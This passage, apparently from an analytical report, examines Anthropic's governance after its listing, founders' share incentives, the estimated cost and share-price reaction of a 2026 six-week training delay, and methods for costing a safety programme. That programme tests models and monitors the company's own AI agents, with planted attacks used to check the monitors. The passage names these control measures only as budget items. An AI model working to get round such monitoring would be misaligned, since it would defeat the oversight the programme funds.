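| Public shareholders | One vote per share | Never more than 49.9% of the vote |
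| The seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | Don't choose the trust's directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Can't dismiss the chief executive directly |
| Employees | Votes on a few special matters | No say in general matters through these votes |

The founders hold their 50.1% through a single share, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who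 controls powerful AI?*.

If the founders want to delay a model, public shareholders can't outvote them. It is less clear who would prevail if the founders wanted to go ahead and the trust wanted to wait. The trust could appoint directors who share its view, and a majority of the board could replace the chief executive. But thezvi reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he describes as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The Los Angeles Times columnist also finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. The public therefore has less protection when the founders want to go ahead than when only investors do.

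### Shares, options and pay

Shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell, and a lower share price would cost the people who make the decision a lot of money. Each founder held roughly 240 million shares before the listing, including some options and stock units, and sold about 3.4 million in the offering, according to Financial Express. At the $83 offer price, each received about $280 million. Each founder's remaining holding was worth roughly $25 billion at the closing price on 30 November, so every 1% fall in the price costs a founder about $250 million.

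These holdings encourage founders to avoid disasters that would ruin the company, but not to consider losses that fall on outsiders. They also make safety bonuses useless for influencing founders, because any plausible bonus would be negligible beside $250 million.

A bonus could work better for other managers. Suppose an executive receives $10 million in shares a year, and a delay would lower the share price by 1%. The executive would lose $100,000, so a $1 million bonus for meeting safety standards would outweigh the loss. But a bonus for having no incidents would reward managers who failed to report them, so it would be better to pay for completed tests and prompt reports.

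It is unclear whether any frontier developer ties a fixed part of executive pay to safety results. The performance reviews in OpenAI's September guidelines could affect pay indirectly.

Options can distort the incentive further. An option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the share trades at $100, a 10% fall in the share price cuts the option's immediate profit by 20%, but once the share is below $50, a further fall costs the owner nothing. Someone paid in options may therefore worry too much about a small delay and too little about a catastrophe. Almost all of the 9.5 million shares listed for Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, are options. He joined in 2024, when the company was worth far less, so his fixed prices are probably low and his options probably behave much like ordinary shares.

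Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Most of this voting power therefore goes to people who have given up part of their personal gain from a higher share price, though they may still want a high price for the charities' sake.

### The decision of 30 November

Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that no particular incident caused the decision. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

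Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This second group is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. Some of the new posts are in security, but the move is still large compared with Glass.ai's disputed count of 119 full-time safety staff at Anthropic.

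As with the 150 engineers it reassigned in the spring, Anthropic mainly loses the work these people no longer do. Revenue per employee, about $6.6 million a year, is a poor measure of that loss because customers don't stop paying when a researcher changes teams. Using it would put the loss for 100 people at $660 million a year.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the security work included fixing more than 18,000 faults in internal systems and setting up restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety and security research is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

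Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. It also treats the delay as the same one Anthropic had already disclosed in October. That seems likely, since both concern the pre-training of a new frontier model and the theft of its weights, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check the dates, if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

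### Estimating the cost of six weeks

Anthropic hasn't said what the delay will cost. An outsider can make a rough estimate:

Cost of delay = R × g × L × D × m

- R is weekly revenue.
- g is the weekly growth in revenue that comes from new models.
- L is the model's commercial life, in weeks, before another one replaces it.
- D is the number of weeks lost after other work has made up part of the delay.
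- m is the share of extra revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

A new model raises revenue by g × L. If models last 26 weeks (L) and new models add 1% to revenue each week (g), each one has to raise revenue by about 26%. Each week of delay then costs about 26% of a week's revenue.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion averaged about $1.3 billion a week. Revenue grew by 45% over the quarter, or 2.9% a week, but some of that growth came from sales staff, extra computing capacity and customers finding new uses for older models. The low, middle and high cases below attribute growth of 0.5%, 1% and 2% a week to new models.

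| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly revenue | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Weekly growth from new models | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Commercial life | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Weeks lost | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Margin on extra revenue | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost of delay | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.0 billion |

Anthropic is losing less than six weeks because it is continuing smaller-scale research. Amodei said the research would make up some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

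The commercial life is harder to guess. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two other models seven weeks later, so a single version can go out of date quickly. But a company can build several versions on one pre-trained model, which is why the table uses longer periods.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11% is the wrong figure for the last step because it subtracts research and other costs that the company pays whether or not the model is late. Using it would shrink the middle estimate to about $150 million. Computing and infrastructure cost about 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, which would leave a margin of 45%. The margin on an extra sale is probably higher, since some of that computing was presumably for training.

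The estimate assumes the model after this one arrives on its original date. If Anthropic never catches up, it loses a similar sum with every later model, or about $1.4 billion a year in the middle case. Revenue could also be much higher by the time the model goes on sale, and the cost would rise in proportion.

Losing customers could cost Anthropic more than delayed sales. Its five biggest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time. If one average customer from the top five left for 26 weeks because a rival had a better model, Anthropic would lose about $0.8 billion in profit, more than the middle estimate. If the delay added one percentage point to the chance that Anthropic falls permanently behind and loses half its value, the expected loss would be about $8 billion.

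The same high valuation makes caution easier to justify. Anthropic was worth about $1.66 trillion at its closing price on the Friday before the announcement, if $83 a share corresponds to $1.5 trillion. A delay that costs $0.7 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the company being destroyed by about 0.04 percentage points. If the delay costs $3 billion, the required reduction is still less than 0.2 points. Nobody can show that six weeks of security and alignment work lowers the risk that much, but an executive could find it plausible, and the calculation leaves out any losses to third parties.

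### The share price that day

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and finished the day up 15.9%, at $106.45. Other AI-linked companies also did well, according to figures in Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026) and Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026).

| Share or index | Change on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.9% |
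| CoreWeave (AI computing) | about +9% |
| Alphabet | more than +7% |
| Nebius (AI computing) | +6.6% |
| Philadelphia chip index | +2.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.45% |
| S&P 500 | +0.65% |

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from the movement of the market. They look at how a share usually moves with the market, predict its return for the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

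Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly it responds to the market. If a is zero and Anthropic normally moves twice as much as the Nasdaq, its predicted rise was 2.9% and its abnormal return was 13%. If CoreWeave's rise is the benchmark instead, the abnormal return is only about seven percentage points.

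An event study normally estimates a and b from months of trading, but Anthropic had traded on only six days before the announcement. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the close on 27 November, before Amodei published anything, they had risen 24% from that low. If the standard deviation of the share's ordinary daily moves is 8%, an abnormal return of 13% is 1.6 standard deviations, below the usual significance threshold of about two.

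Other news also affected the shares that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, and that funds tracking an index have to buy the shares in it. Shares don't always rise when they join an index, and SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports that AI shares in general were recovering from a sell-off. Unconfirmed rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its models were.

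Amodei's essay contained several pieces of news, including a call for laws that would slow every frontier developer. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. An investor who thought these proposals made a general slowdown more likely might have bought Anthropic shares because weaker competition would protect the company's position. The same investor might react quite differently to a delay that Anthropic took alone. If the delay was the one disclosed in October, investors also knew about much of it before they bought their shares.

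The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. It added about $260 billion to Anthropic's value, almost 400 times the middle estimate of what the delay cost. Even the high estimate of $3 billion is less than 0.2% of the company's value. The shares often move by several percent a day, so their price couldn't have shown whether investors objected to a cost that small, even if nothing else had happened on 30 November.

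A better test would compare many safety delays at several listed developers, using price changes in the minutes after each announcement. Only one listed company focuses entirely on AI, so that evidence may take years to collect.

### Whether investors will keep tolerating delays

The offering is better evidence that investors tolerate caution. They bought about 980 million shares at $83, above the initial range of $70 to $78, after Anthropic disclosed a training delay of more than a month and warned that its public purpose might cost them money. They may have bought despite the delay rather than because of it, but leadership only needs investors to tolerate a delay in order to approve one. The offering and a concurrent private placement also raised about $107 billion, so Anthropic can afford to delay training.

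There is also a strong case that competition will wear down this tolerance. Some analysts and experts told Wang and Soni that no leading lab would slow down if that gave its rivals an advantage, because valuations can change with each release. Anthropic also has large computing commitments, most of which it can't cancel. The Los Angeles Times puts them at roughly $500 billion, and thezvi at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure, spread over ten years, is nearly $1 billion a week, compared with weekly revenue of about $1.3 billion.

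The founders' voting control protects them from a shareholder revolt but not from these bills or from employees whose shares are losing value. The Los Angeles Times column compares Anthropic's stated purpose with "Don't be evil", the motto that Google's founders used when their company listed in 2004. Seven years later, when those founders still had voting control, American regulators accused Google of deceiving users about their privacy. One company's record on privacy is thin evidence about AI safety, but it shows that founder control doesn't guarantee that a company will live up to its stated principles.

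Investors haven't yet had to accept a delay that visibly hurt sales. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before the listing, and the pre-training it postponed would not have produced anything to sell for some time. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the company chose a delay nobody would feel. Pre-training could equally be a sensible stage at which to stop, because thieves have less to steal if a company secures its systems before the model exists.

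A harder test could come in 2027 if Anthropic extends the delay past January and OpenAI or Google releases a clearly better model. Customers may then start to leave, and the loss would appear in the quarterly results that Anthropic now has to publish.

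## One proposal costed by each method

The methods described so far can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proposal. Suppose a safety team asks for a programme that tests each new model for dangerous behaviour and monitors the company's own AI agents while they work. It would cost $190 million a year: $40 million for staff, $100 million for compute and $50 million for delay. All figures for this developer are illustrative.

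### The company's accounts

Without the programme, the developer faces an 8% chance each year of a serious incident that would cost it $3 billion. The programme would halve that chance to 4%, cutting the developer's expected loss by $120 million a year. It would also keep customers who would otherwise leave, preserving $40 million a year in profit. The total gain is $160 million a year, $30 million less than the programme costs.

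A shortfall of $30 million is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), guidance for British officials, recommends checking this with a switching value, or break-even value, which is the value of an input at which an option stops being worth its cost. In the Treasury's example, a project with an initial investment of £2 million would stay worthwhile until that investment reached about £2.58 million. For a proposal that fails, the same calculation gives the size of the error that would reverse the answer.

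| Input (illustrative) | Estimate | Break-even value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a serious incident | $3 billion | $3.75 billion | +25% |
| Fall in its yearly probability | 4 points | 5 points | +25% |
| Profit from customers kept | $40 million | $70 million | +75% |
| Compute | $100 million | $70 million | −30% |
| Delay | $50 million | $20 million | −60% |

Each row changes only one input. The programme also breaks even if the cost of an incident and the fall in its probability are both 12% higher than estimated. Nobody can estimate either that closely. In SaferAI's model of ransomware, the high estimate of yearly losses was about 200 times the low one. A finance director who rejects the programme because of the $30 million is therefore treating a near tie as a clear result.

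A different delay figure could change the result without any new evidence about risk. If rivals slow down too, the developer recovers most of the $50 million later, and the programme passes. But if the $40 million is revenue mistakenly counted as profit, and the profit margin is 50%, the shortfall would grow to $50 million.

### Adding a catastrophe

Suppose the programme also lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The developer can lose no more than its own value of $1.3 trillion, so the reduction is worth $130 million a year to the company. The programme now passes, with a net value of $100 million.

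Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10,000, but the break-even value is easier to discuss. The programme needs another $30 million of benefit, which requires a reduction of about 1 in 43,000 ($30 million divided by $1.3 trillion). Leadership can approve the programme if it thinks the true reduction is at least that large, without agreeing on an exact figure.

If the catastrophe would cost the world $20 trillion, including the company's own loss, the same reduction is worth $2 billion a year instead of $130 million, and the break-even reduction falls to about 1 in 670,000. Even if the developer's experts had estimates of the reduction ranging from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000, they should all agree that the programme is worthwhile for society, though they could still disagree about whether it pays for the company.

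Counting the full $20 trillion makes it hard to reject any proposal, though. A $190 million programme whose only benefit was to lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 would pass, and a safety team could claim an effect that small for almost any project. The developer couldn't afford all of these projects, so it would still need a way to rank them.

American regulators also use break-even analysis when they can't put a figure on a benefit. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends it for most such cases. Farber (2014) is more sceptical in *Breaking Bad?*. He points out that officials turn to the method because they can't make a reliable estimate, so they may not be able to give a reliable range either. Officials failed to anticipate that terrorists might fly planes into buildings, or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear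 meltdown. An agency that approves similar projects for years without a disaster can also learn to ignore the risk, and so could a developer that has released ten models safely.

Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it lowers it by 1 in 2,000. The programme will probably fall short of the 1 in 43,000 it needs to break even. But the average reduction is about 1 in 17,000, which is worth $77 million a year to the company, so the programme is a good investment.

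His essay lists things that could go wrong but doesn't measure how often they do. These possible problems are good reasons to distrust a narrow range and to ask how likely a very large effect is. They are weaker reasons to give up break-even values, because a single estimate of the benefit would rest on the same guesses and make them harder to see.

### A spending ceiling, a risk limit and a fixed share

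The expected loss from the serious incident is 8% of $3 billion, or $240 million a year. The Gordon-Loeb ceiling is 37% of that loss, or about $88 million, which is less than half the programme's cost.

The 37% result does not hold in every case. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet all of the model's original conditions but in which the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, acknowledges exceptions but notes that mathematicians have extended the result to many other patterns of returns.

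The dispute doesn't matter much here because the programme removes only $120 million of the expected loss from the incident, so paying $190 million for that alone would lose money whatever the ceiling is. A ceiling is more useful earlier, when a company knows roughly what it stands to lose but not what protection would achieve. It's also hard to extend to the catastrophe, because the net-value calculation uses only the change in the catastrophe's probability, while the ceiling depends on its total probability. If the yearly probability is above about 1 in 4,700, the company's ceiling for both risks together is higher than $190 million.

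If leadership sets a risk limit of a 5% yearly chance of a serious incident, the current 8% is too high and the developer has to act. The safety team then only has to explain why a cheaper measure wouldn't be enough.

Suppose a smaller version of the programme monitors only the most capable agents and runs most of its tests without holding up releases. It costs $90 million a year: $30 million for staff, $50 million for compute and $10 million for delay. It cuts the chance of a serious incident to 5%, keeps $30 million of profit, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. It only just meets the limit, and it is worth $30 million a year to the company even without counting the lower chance of a catastrophe.

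With the company's share of the catastrophe included, the full programme has a net value of $100 million and the smaller version $95 million. The extra $100 million of spending buys only $105 million of benefit. A team would miss this if it compared its full request only with doing nothing.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical manufacturer that spends $1 million at a time on protecting its databases. The databases most likely to be breached don't get the most money, because the first few million dollars remove nearly all of their risk.

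Under a fixed share, the proposal's compute only has to fit within what is left of the reserve. Suppose the developer reserves $400 million of compute a year for safety, and existing projects use $330 million of it. The smaller version fits within the remaining $70 million, but the full one exceeds it by $30 million, so leadership would have to end another project or raise the share. If the share excludes monitoring, much of the programme would need compute from elsewhere. Leadership would have to approve the staff and the delay separately.

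| Method | Answer for the full programme (illustrative) | Input that decides it | Who could dispute it | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's accounts | Reject: $30 million short | Cost of an incident and the fall in its probability | Security staff, who may expect a worse incident | Spending after the Hugging Face breach |
| Accounts plus a capped catastrophe | Approve: $100 million ahead | Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Finance staff, who can't check it | Anthropic's six-week training delay |
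| Everyone's losses | Approve: $1.97 billion ahead | Whether outsiders' losses count | Shareholders, who would pay | Jones's model |
| Gordon-Loeb ceiling | Reject: limit of $88 million for the incident | How quickly returns to spending fall | Engineers whose fixes work only when complete | SaferAI's ransomware scenario |
| Risk limit of 5% | Act, but $90 million may be enough | The limit and the estimated risk | Outside assessors, or directors who want a lower limit | AI Futures Project's monthly ceiling |
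| Fixed share of compute | Wait: $30 million of compute short | Size of the share and what counts as safety | Other safety teams, who need the same chips | OpenAI's 2023 pledge |

Anyone who knows these answers in advance can pick the method that gives the result they want. A safety team would count everyone's losses, and an executive who wanted the chips would use only the company's accounts. Leadership would therefore do better to choose the method before it sees the proposals.

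A risk limit and a net-value calculation work well together. The company can use the limit to decide whether doing nothing is acceptable, then use the calculation to compare the versions that meet the limit. The limit isn't enough by itself, because it covers only the serious incident. A measure could bring that risk down to 5% without making a catastrophe any less likely.

### Putting the estimates to a board

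Company boards already have to judge uncertain estimates of rare losses when they oversee cybersecurity, and two guides describe how to present these estimates. The *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) is from NACD, an American association of company directors. *Engaging with Boards to improve the management of cyber security risk* is from NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity agency, and is for staff who present to boards.

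In surveys that NACD cites, 43% of directors at public companies and 56% at private ones said it was very or extremely important to improve management's reporting on cyber risk. The handbook recommends a two-page memo for each board meeting and a half-hour session every quarter. It also recommends that reports give plausible ranges of loss with their likelihood, and that budget requests show how much risk the money would remove. NCSC warns that a security leader is more likely to get 15 minutes than two hours. It advises presenters to describe risk in one way throughout, so a board paper on the monitoring programme shouldn't contain all six methods.

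One table could hold most of what the directors need. The ranges in this table run from every estimate turning out badly to every estimate turning out well, so the extremes are unlikely.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Smaller version | Full programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $90 million ($75 million to $105 million) | $190 million ($160 million to $220 million) |
| Chance of a serious incident, now 8% | 5% (3.5% to 6.5%) | 4% (2% to 6%) |
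| Net value to the company, without a catastrophe | +$30 million (−$45 million to +$105 million) | −$30 million (−$140 million to +$80 million) |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even | None | 1 in 43,000 |
| Safety team's estimate of that fall | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both versions meet the 5% limit on their central estimates, but neither meets it at the pessimistic end of its range. The board has to say whether the limit applies to the central estimate or to a cautious one. If it applies to a cautious one, even $190 million a year isn't enough.

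The table lists the catastrophe in separate rows because its probability is a different kind of estimate from the others. If the team had added $130 million to the benefits, a director who distrusted that figure might have distrusted the whole table. HM Treasury also tells officials to consider effects they can't put a price on alongside the summary figures. Here, one such effect might be the loss of public trust in the whole industry.

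NCSC advises presenters to keep "doomsday" language for risks that warrant it. This advice is awkward for an AI safety team, because its proposal may concern a real catastrophe. The team can describe the catastrophe in one plain sentence, give the break-even value, and let the directors ask for more detail. It shouldn't leave the catastrophe out to seem moderate, because the full programme's benefit to the company doesn't cover its cost unless the catastrophe is counted.

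The team also shouldn't make the board's decisions for it. NCSC reminds security leaders that they advise and that only the board can decide how much risk to accept. In this example, the board also has to decide whose losses count. For the company alone, the two versions are almost equally good. If outsiders' losses count, the full programme is better by $940 million a year. The memo could put the choice like this:

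The smaller programme costs $90 million a year and should bring the chance of a serious incident down to our 5% limit. The full programme costs $100 million more. For the company alone, the extra money is worth spending only if it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at least a further 1 in 22,000. We think it would lower it by about 1 in 20,000, but we can't measure this. If the board wants to count harm to people outside the company, we recommend the full programme.

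Directors will probably ask where the numbers came from. NACD suggests asking whether anyone independent has validated the model behind a cyber-risk estimate. For the monitoring programme, an outside evaluator with no stake in the budget could review the probabilities. The memo should also name whoever made each important estimate, so that a director can talk to them before the meeting. Outside board meetings, directors may be more willing to ask about things they don't understand, so NCSC recommends having the longer discussions there.

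The smaller version has to be one the safety team would be willing to run. If the team offers a useless one to make the full request look reasonable, a board short of money may choose it. Leadership may also learn to expect a cheaper version of every proposal, and teams would then inflate their first requests.

A review date lets the board approve something without settling every disagreement. Suppose it funds the smaller version now and decides about the rest in six months. By then the team will know how much compute the monitoring uses, how many false alarms it raises and how long it delays releases. The team could also run simulated attacks and count how many the monitors catch.

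The board won't learn much from a year without a serious incident, because the chance of such a year is 92% if the yearly risk is 8% and 96% if it is 4%. It should therefore agree in advance which observable results would lead it to change the programme. For example, it could expand the programme if the monitors catch at least 90% of the planted attacks, and redesign it if they catch fewer than 60%.

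The cost of delaying the extra spending by six months depends on whose losses count. The delay saves the company $50 million but costs it about $52.5 million in expected benefits, a net loss of about $2.5 million. If everyone's losses are counted, the delay costs about $470 million.

This guidance rests mostly on professional experience. NCSC says following its advice makes a team more likely to get the money it needs, but it doesn't compare teams that did and didn't follow it. A clear two-page memo can show the directors which of a safety team's probabilities the decision depends on, but it won't make those probabilities more reliable.
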